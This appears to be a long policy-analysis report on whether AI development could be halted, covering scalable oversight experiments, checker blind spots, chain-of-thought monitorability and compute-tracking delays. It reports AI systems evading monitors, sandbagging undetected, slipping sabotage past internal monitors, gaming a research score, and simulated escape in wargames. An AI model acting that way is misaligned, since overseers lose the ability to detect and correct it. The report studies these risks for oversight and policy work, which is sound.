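Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested deliberate deception. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In each of four games, one side (the Guard) tried to keep control and the other (the Houdini) tried to get past it. Engels and colleagues recorded how often each model beat each of the others and gave every model separate ratings for the two roles:

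chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the Guard's rating at the game and H is the Houdini's. The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' Arena scores, which they used as a measure of general ability, and fitted a line for each role. They used the lines to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini whose Arena score was 400 points higher.

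| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a short program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

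A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, which partly explains why it looks by far the safest game. In the other games, a Guard acting at random would almost never win, so even a 10 per cent win rate reflects some skill.

A gap of 400 points is very large, about five times the spread that covered at least eight developers on Arena in March 2026. But the estimates already assume the Guard can use a chain of intermediate models, in which the trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every link works, so three links that each work 80 per cent of the time, and fail independently, give a chain that works only 51 per cent of the time.

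The figures are also extrapolations from the fitted lines, and one is hard to reconcile with the game results. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards, yet the estimate is that the Guard loses nine times in ten. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

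The games differ from real oversight in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The models acted out deception because they were instructed to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, whereas a real attack might be spread across several files. In the wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments like these.

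### A constant gap can become more dangerous

The fitted lines have an implication for anyone who tracks the gap over time. If g is the Guard's general ability, and the two roles gain m_G and m_H rating points for each point of general ability, then:

Houdini's advantage = m_H × gap + (m_H − m_G) × g + a constant

The second term changes as models improve, even if the gap stays the same. Suppose the Houdini gains one rating point for each point of general ability, the Guard gains half a point, and models of equal ability are evenly matched today. With a gap of 100 points in general ability, the Guard wins 36 per cent of the time. If both models then improve by 200 points, the Guard wins only 24 per cent of the time. If instead the Guard gains a full point and the Houdini half a point, the same improvement raises the Guard's win rate from 43 to 57 per cent.

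A developer that always used a checker 18 months older than its best model might therefore find checking getting better for some kinds of work and worse for others. These games suggest that code is the kind to worry about, and developers already use AI to write a lot of it.

### Can a weak model train a strong one?

Instead of checking finished work, a trusted model can supply the answers from which a stronger one learns. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried this at OpenAI with models of very different sizes. They measured how much of the strong model's potential the weak teacher brought out:

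share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered around half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in ability, but almost nothing from the weakest teachers. They usually recovered about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is the closest of the three to how developers teach models to behave well, and recovery was low even when teacher and student were fairly close in ability.

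The effect of a wider gap varied by task. For a given teacher, stronger students recovered a larger share on language tasks and a smaller share at chess. Students also learned some of their teachers' errors.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a far better result from April 2026. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small open models. Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agents also found unexpected ways to game the score, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

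The student's earlier training may matter as much as the size of the gap. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that training with scarce data or unreliable feedback worked best for models whose written reasoning already supported their answers. Other models tended to memorise answers, which raised their training scores but taught them little they could use elsewhere.

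### Checkers that share the same blind spots

A checker is useful only if it is right where the other model is wrong. If a strong model's work contains 100 faults and the checker misses 20 per cent of them, 20 get through. But if half the faults come from blind spots that the checker shares, it misses all 50 of those and 20 per cent of the rest, so 60 get through.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. They started from an existing formula:

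similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the formula subtracts that expected agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

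The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Alibaba model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Alibaba model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Meta model's, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same test, 51 per cent to 41. In training, student models also gained less from teacher models that resembled them.

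Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Replacing a checker with a stronger one could therefore narrow the gap in ability but lose some of the independence that made the checker useful. Using another company's model might help, since Lu and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found checking particularly effective when the two models came from different families.

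The study shows a correlation in multiple-choice tests of older models. Nobody has yet shown that a checker would catch more if it were less similar to the model it checks but equally able. Still, the study suggests that a developer should record how often its checker and its strongest model fail on the same problems, as well as the difference in their scores.

### How the gap can jump overnight

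Calling a model "trusted" is a judgement that can change even if the model does not. A developer might trust a model because it is too weak to plan and carry out a deception, or because tests and its written reasoning are good evidence that it is not trying to deceive.

How fast the gap grows depends on why a model is trusted. If a model has to be weak to be trusted, its score cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, and the gap widens by the frontier's full 14 points a year, or 42 points in three years. The figure of 21 points for an 18-month-old model rests on the more hopeful assumption that developers will gather enough evidence to trust each new model within 18 months of its release.

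Suppose a developer's strongest model scores 170, its best trusted model scores 150 and the next best trusted model scores 138. Suppose also that checking stops working at a gap of 40 points, although nobody has established such a figure. The gap is 20 points, and if it grows by 14 points a year, it will reach 40 in about 17 months. Then testers discover that the model scoring 150 can hide a flaw in its work, so the developer stops trusting it and falls back on the model scoring 138. The gap is now 32 points, and at the same rate it will reach 40 in just under seven months.

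The gap can widen suddenly when a developer loses a trusted model, even if no model's capabilities have changed. A developer that needs a year's notice could go from having five months to spare to being five months late within a day. It could lose several trusted models at once if they had similar training, or if it had cleared them all with the same faulty test. The gap can also narrow suddenly if researchers find a convincing way to show that a stronger model is safe to rely on.

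Because of these jumps, a chart of ECI scores cannot show the gap by itself. Someone also has to keep a list of which models the developer trusts, for which kinds of work and on what evidence, and note when the evidence changes.

### Astra's reasoning is harder to read

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, which people or other models can check for signs of bad intent. This important kind of evidence became weaker in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought reveals less about any misbehaviour.

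Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control the content of its reasoning. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

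*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that Astra's monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions where the model is under no pressure to evade its monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that the drop held across most output lengths.

OpenAI argues that Astra is nevertheless better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence in its favour, but some of the drop could be because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned in a 9 September clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI also says developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their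 reasoning.

Astra's checkers today have less evidence to work with than they would if an equally capable model reasoned more openly. Testing how often the checker catches bad work could reveal this disadvantage, which the ECI gap between Astra and its checker cannot measure.

The change also affects which models developers can trust later. Under the hopeful assumption above, Astra will be ready to check the frontier models of March 2028, when it will be 18 months old. If OpenAI still can't tell from Astra's reasoning whether to trust it, the company will have to rely on an older model or find another kind of evidence.

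Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says the model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

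OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without one, the newest trustworthy model at developers that rely on readable reasoning to establish trust could be one from before that readability was lost. The gap between that model and their latest one would then widen with every release.

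## What else decides whether a fallback is available?

A halt could be infeasible even if all five indicators looked good. Suppose three companies are at the frontier, inspectors can reach nearly every AI chip, and a dangerous model would still cost billions to train. Nobody has leaked dangerous weights, and trusted models are nearly as capable as the models they check. A halt would still fail if AI systems could continue the research on their own, if inspectors had no equipment for checking what the chips are doing, or if the United States or China refused to take part.

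### When models can do the research

The halt Barnett describes restricts both AI training and research into making it more efficient. Inspectors might keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed.

Barnett warns that these restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. A secret programme would then need chips more than it needed well-known scientists. It could also make progress just by running existing models, which his proposed halt would allow if they weren't dangerous.

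Developers could instruct their models to refuse such work, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to writing this rule. But anyone who had the weights could train the model to stop refusing, as with other refusals.

To track how far automation has gone, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics.

| Source of the data | What the metrics cover |
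|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; AI teams compared with human and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Researchers' estimates of their own productivity; the use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; faults in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
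| Company data | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute is divided among activities; compute as a share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

Several of these metrics concern the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company's AI systems produce 1,000 results a week that need checking and its staff check 900, the gap is 100. If the systems then triple their output, the gap grows to 1,200 even if better tools let the staff check twice as many results.

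Most of the metrics are ambiguous on their own, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. For example, compute could become a larger share of research spending because AI systems replaced people or because the company bought chips for a bigger training run. Outsiders can estimate some metrics, such as the number of researchers, from public sources. For more sensitive ones, such as attempts at subversion, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments.

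For a halt, the most relevant metric is how much better teams of people and AI perform than teams of AI alone. If the gap is large, limits on people still slow research down, but those limits achieve little once AI teams do just as well without people.

### A quarter of the work, or twice the speed?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The percentage does not show how much faster the research went. Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

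Anthropic has also set a threshold for speed. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company would reach it when its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

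METR's 11-week investigation, published in November, casts doubt on that. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

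Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on how one interprets the threshold. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace, short of double. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. The interval is wide enough to allow either answer.

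Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company analysis that would address the threshold. He also defended Anthropic's redactions, saying details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

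The estimate has risen as METR and Anthropic have added newer models. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

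Staff surveys give much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in its May review of the company's February risk report. It also said there that Anthropic had overlooked, in its argument, how much research could speed up before it was fully automated.

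Controlled trials are more reliable, but they are getting harder to run. METR found in a 2025 trial that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but when METR tried to run a second study, wider use of AI skewed the selection of participants, so METR had to change the design.

Other evidence suggests that automation is less advanced elsewhere. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than forecasts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Naam had little Anthropic data, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right.

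Limits on human researchers would probably still slow progress today. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. In tests published in July, AI agents could do the engineering for a research paper but showed poor judgement about what was worth publishing.

Nobody has established how much automation would be too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises this problem about all such metrics, and adds that counting the faults reviewers missed comes too late to prevent those faults.

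The speed-up in research matters for a halt well before AI can work alone. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a 500-fold margin lasts 5.7 years. If research on training methods went twice as fast, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year and the margin would last 2.8 years.

### Inspectors cannot use tools that do not exist

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures that a halt might use, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers. They judged that 15 faced no technical obstacle, 12 needed significant work, and 8 lacked even a working prototype. The last group includes chips that enforce limits on their own use and AI systems that audit developers. Most of the halt plans they examined rely on some of the measures in that group.

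A halt can rely on several layers of verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), whom Barnett cites, propose six for agreements on large-scale AI. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, three layers would miss 12.5 per cent and all six would miss 1.6 per cent. States that started a halt with only three layers ready would therefore miss about eight times as many violations as states with all six.

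Ansari estimates that preparation takes roughly two to three years for tools whose basic technology exists and five to ten for those that still lack key components. In the earlier study of hardware, Ansari found that the tools a treaty most needs, such as secure counters inside chips, are the least mature.

Ansari's September review covers 20 ways to monitor how people use models. Commercial technology already supports 15 of them, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state that was running the models itself. A halt that had to cover AI systems doing research would depend on this kind of monitoring.

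### The usable period is an overlap

Verification tools improve with work, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. A halt is usable only after the last necessary tool is ready and before the first necessary condition fails:

usable period = date the first condition fails − date the last tool is ready

If the result is negative, the halt is never available, even though every report on the tools shows progress.

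The table applies this to the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, using the dates by which a project within the ceiling could match the largest known training run of September 2025. The assumptions are that preparation starts in January 2027, a halt relying on visits by inspectors takes one year to set up, and near-term tools take two. Secure counters arrive in mid-2032 at the earliest.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ceiling becomes too high | Usable period with visits alone | If near-term tools are necessary | If secure counters are necessary |
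|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | May 2031 | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | None |
| 6× | March 2029 | 14 months | 2 months | None |
| 16× | December 2027 | None | None | None |
| 60× | March 2027 | None | None | None |

The one-year figure for visits is an assumption, and a dangerous model may need much more or less compute than the 2025 run. Even so, the table shows that usable time depends heavily on which tools governments insist on. They might have more than a year at the middle rate if they would accept a halt based on visits, but none at any of these rates if they insisted on secure counters.

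Governments can lengthen the usable period by lowering the ceiling, though this makes inspections more intrusive, or by choosing a plan that is easier to verify. Barnett and colleagues describe one such plan, a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rivals could check it fairly easily, because chip factories are few and large, and satellite images or electricity use can show whether they are running. But the moratorium would leave existing chips in place, and each year of delay would roughly triple their total computing power, based on a 2025 forecast they cite that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years.

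Political support may also grow while other conditions get worse. Barnett and colleagues consider a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. By then they might have the will to halt development, but dangerous models might already exist. If the monitoring tools were not ready, leaders might have to switch the chips off.

### Dependence on AI

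As businesses, armed forces and households come to rely on AI, governments will find it harder to restrain the technology. Barnett notes that investors are also putting large sums into data centres, expecting models to keep improving. Even a halt that left existing models in use would disappoint those investors. A recall would take away a model that people already used.

Surveys can measure how many people use AI, but use is different from dependence. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, 47 per cent of software developers used AI tools every day in 2025 and, more recently, half of Google's new code came from AI. A company whose programmers can still write the code themselves would work more slowly without AI, while one that had dismissed its programmers might be unable to fix its own software.

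A better measure would be how long an organisation could keep working if its AI stopped. Hospitals and banks could measure this by switching their AI off for a day, much as they test backup generators. Governments could then collect the results for essential services to see which would need a replacement before a recall became practical.

People who depend on AI don't always support it. Barnett expects that medical advances or attachment to AI companions could turn voters against a halt, but that lost jobs and criminal misuse could lead them to support one. AI companies will probably lobby against restraint, and they may use their own models to persuade the public.

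### What governments and developers have said and signed

The biggest developers endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. METR finished its work at Anthropic nearly seven weeks after the call and still found that the pace had doubled. This shows that an endorsement is a poor guide to what a developer is doing, but not that Amodei was insincere. Seven weeks is a short time to slow a large company, and Anthropic has delayed training its next flagship model.

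The companies' September agreement with the White House on auditors and internal controls could produce better information about models, but it does not commit anyone to stop. The administration has generally encouraged companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports.

Axios reported the same month that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A dialogue maintains the diplomatic contact that a joint halt needs, but it doesn't require either government to admit inspectors. There is some precedent for such inspections. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

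Signatures and statements are easy to count, but governments can give them with little effort. Analysts can also track spending on training inspectors, laws that let inspectors enter data centres, and trial visits by foreign officials. These would be stronger evidence, because a government that did not expect to use such measures would have less reason to adopt them.

Analysts have to use judgement to estimate how likely two leaders are to order a halt, and that likelihood can change with an election or one serious accident. They could give the estimate as a dated probability, separate from closure time. If a halt were technically usable for 14 months and there was a 20 per cent chance that both governments would agree to it in that time, officials would need to know both figures, because more diplomacy would do little to extend the 14 months and more inspectors would do little to make agreement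 more likely.

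## Why do the signals arrive late or mislead careful observers?

Officials who want to know how long a halt will remain feasible depend on figures that other people collected months earlier. Those figures can mislead even when everyone who produced them was careful and honest.

### Half a doubling behind

On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The latest results from Nvidia, the largest seller, covered a quarter that had ended in July. A typical chip in those results had been sold in mid-June:

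delay = half a quarter (1.5 months) + time from the end of the quarter to publication (3 months) = 4.5 months

That is half the doubling time, so if the trend continued, sales were already about 1.4 times the latest quarterly figure on the day Epoch AI published it. The figure for the total stock of chips was from July, only three months earlier, but at 2.6-fold growth a year the stock would have grown by another 27 per cent since then.

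Chips also take time to install. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, although by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks, according to Epoch AI. If installation takes three months, sales figures up to July can be used to estimate the number of chips running in October reasonably well, but they miss chips delivered after July. Those chips matter for a halt because a hidden project could be installing them.

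A new generation of chips can make the delay more misleading. Epoch AI found some evidence of slowing sales growth, but the evidence was not statistically significant. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any revenue from them, so the apparent slowdown may have been only a lull between generations. Sales can also jump within one reporting period. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* spreads sales evenly across each reporting period, so a jump partway through would look gradual.

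Headlines can suggest a change that did not happen. In January, Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and in October it reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. The January figure covered all the chips in the world, while the October figure covered only each quarter's sales, so comparing them does not show that growth slowed.

### A small remainder from two large estimates

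Nobody can count unmonitored chips directly. Analysts estimate how many chips exist and subtract the ones they can locate, so a modest error in the total becomes a large error in the remainder. Suppose analysts estimate that the world has 20 million H100e, and inspectors have found 19 million. If the true total is 5 per cent higher than the estimate, 2 million are missing instead of 1 million.

Real estimates have errors of this size. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its revenue from each kind of chip by an estimated price. This method gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the number at 3 million, excluding China. An error of 15 per cent is respectable for a sales estimate, but it amounts to 460,000 chips, each faster than an H100. For comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China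 by the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s.

The smuggled chips are also hard to see in the figures for individual owners. Epoch AI does not explicitly model smuggling when it divides the world's chips among companies and countries, so a smuggled chip can be counted in the world total but not in China's. Customs records offer a partial check, and in October Epoch AI launched a database that uses them to estimate how AI chips are distributed among countries.

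### The largest known training run is an old one

In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's year-old Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have almost certainly trained larger models since, but Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A chart of known training runs could therefore level off because developers stopped publishing the details.

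Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a leading model in July 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match each model falls sixfold a year from its release, a secret project within the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 by about December 2028 and the 2026 model by about November 2030. (The earlier estimate of March 2029 for a run of Grok 4's size counted from September 2025 instead of the model's release in July.) If the first dangerous model is one from 2026, an analyst using the last published compute figure, Grok 4's, would predict the ceiling's failure about 23 months too soon.

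The delay in chip sales figures makes a halt look safer than it is, while the missing training data could make it look closer to failing than it is. An analyst therefore can't correct for old data by always assuming the situation is worse than reported.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Developers also have models that they do not sell to the public. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. A ranking of generally available models would leave it out. METR publishes its measurements only after a model is public, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable models.

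Unreleased models can make the number of frontier developers look too high or too low. In June 2026, four developers had public models within seven ECI points of the leader. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each been holding back a model seven points better than their public one, Google and Meta would have been more than 13 points behind, and the true count would have been two. If instead Alibaba and Z.ai had each been holding back a model two points better, the count would have been six.

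The size of the lead is uncertain for the same reason. Public scores understate it if the leader is holding back and overstate it if a rival is. Google may have been holding back in June, when it appeared to be about five months behind. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had to overtake Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis index, PYMNTS reported. That does not settle whether Google had been holding back, because the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI use different tests and Google may have improved quickly.

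For open-weight models, the usual error is to underestimate how long a capability takes to spread. Suppose a developer has a new capability for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The published lag is four months, but the capability took seven months to spread. Defenders can use the extra three months only if the developer warns them, as Anthropic did with its attack on encryption standards.

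Outsiders can partly check for hidden models using estimates of each developer's compute use, such as those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer that seems far behind but uses as much compute as the leader may have a better model in development. Testing models before release would be a more direct check. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on tests of the model dated the same day, which suggests that the testers had early access.

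### Tests with too few hard tasks

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

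The choice of tasks matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the difference comes from how much a few tasks can affect the result.

A model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the point of 50 per cent success towards longer tasks.

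Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's published range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, the March correction amounts to about four weeks of progress, while this range spans about eleven months. A developer could not use a measurement this imprecise to determine whether it had a six-month lead.

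The range is wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January from 170 to 228, and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. None of the models had changed, so an analyst who joined the old results to the new ones would have mistaken a change in the test for progress in the models. By February, even the larger set was nearly too easy, according to METR's *February 2026 progress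 report* (2026).

A test that is too easy makes the gap between trusted and untrusted models look smaller than it is. Suppose a trusted model can complete four-hour tasks and the untrusted model it checks can complete 64-hour tasks, but the test cannot measure anything beyond 16 hours. The untrusted model then appears to handle tasks four times as long as the trusted model can, when the true ratio is sixteen. If five ECI points correspond to a doubling in task length, the gap looks like 10 points instead of 20. Different developers' models can also appear equally capable because they have all reached the top of the test.

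METR has proposed a measure that does not need a fixed set of tasks. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that the results for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300 in a trial on speeding up the training of a small language model. However, the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random variation, and METR considers its estimate of what people spend per improvement very uncertain.

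### One model, two scores on the same day

A score also depends on the software around the model. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like problems that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

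The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other developers' models, because all the models can use the same software. The higher score is better evidence of what someone with good tools could get Astra to do. An analyst would overestimate OpenAI's lead by comparing the higher score with a rival's score on the standard software, and would underestimate the danger from Astra by looking only at its standard score.

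### When the same number comes to mean something else

A measurement can be accurate and up to date but no longer reflect what people use it to judge. For example, governments use training compute as a guide to a model's capability, but part of that capability now comes from the compute used when the model runs.

Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay below a legal limit on training compute, including using unusually large amounts of compute to run the model. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass might need only 10^24, the draft treaty's ceiling, if the model could reason at length or try many times. If the training compute needed falls sixfold each year, this hundredfold saving would cut the time until the ceiling fails from three and a half years to about eleven months, without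 changing any published measure of training compute. Nobody has shown a saving this large for a dangerous capability, and the extra compute used to run the model could make the project easier to find.

Chip counts are becoming less informative in a similar way. The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but running AI agents depends on more than that. In November, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the peak computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. An unchanged limit on the number of H100e outside inspectors' reach would have become less strict, at least as a way to stop people from running a dangerous model.

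Benchmark scores can also err in the opposite direction, making AI look more useful than it is. Naam compared task lengths predicted from ECI scores with internal records from two developers. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predicted tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Part of this difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves at least a threefold difference.

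Epoch AI found a similar problem when it gave six models real work from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. METR (2026) also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. A government that judged the automation of AI research from benchmarks alone might therefore conclude too early that limits on human researchers no longer worked.

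### Changes that no trend predicts

GPT-6 Astra also showed how quickly a new model can overtake a forecast. Researchers had measured the length of tasks that models could complete without writing out any reasoning for monitors to read. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came out in September 2026, five months after the data ended, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

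The estimate is rough, because Astra came close to solving every task in the test. But even the bottom of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. The new architecture that Astra reportedly uses may explain the jump. The researchers could not have seen its effect in the results of earlier models.

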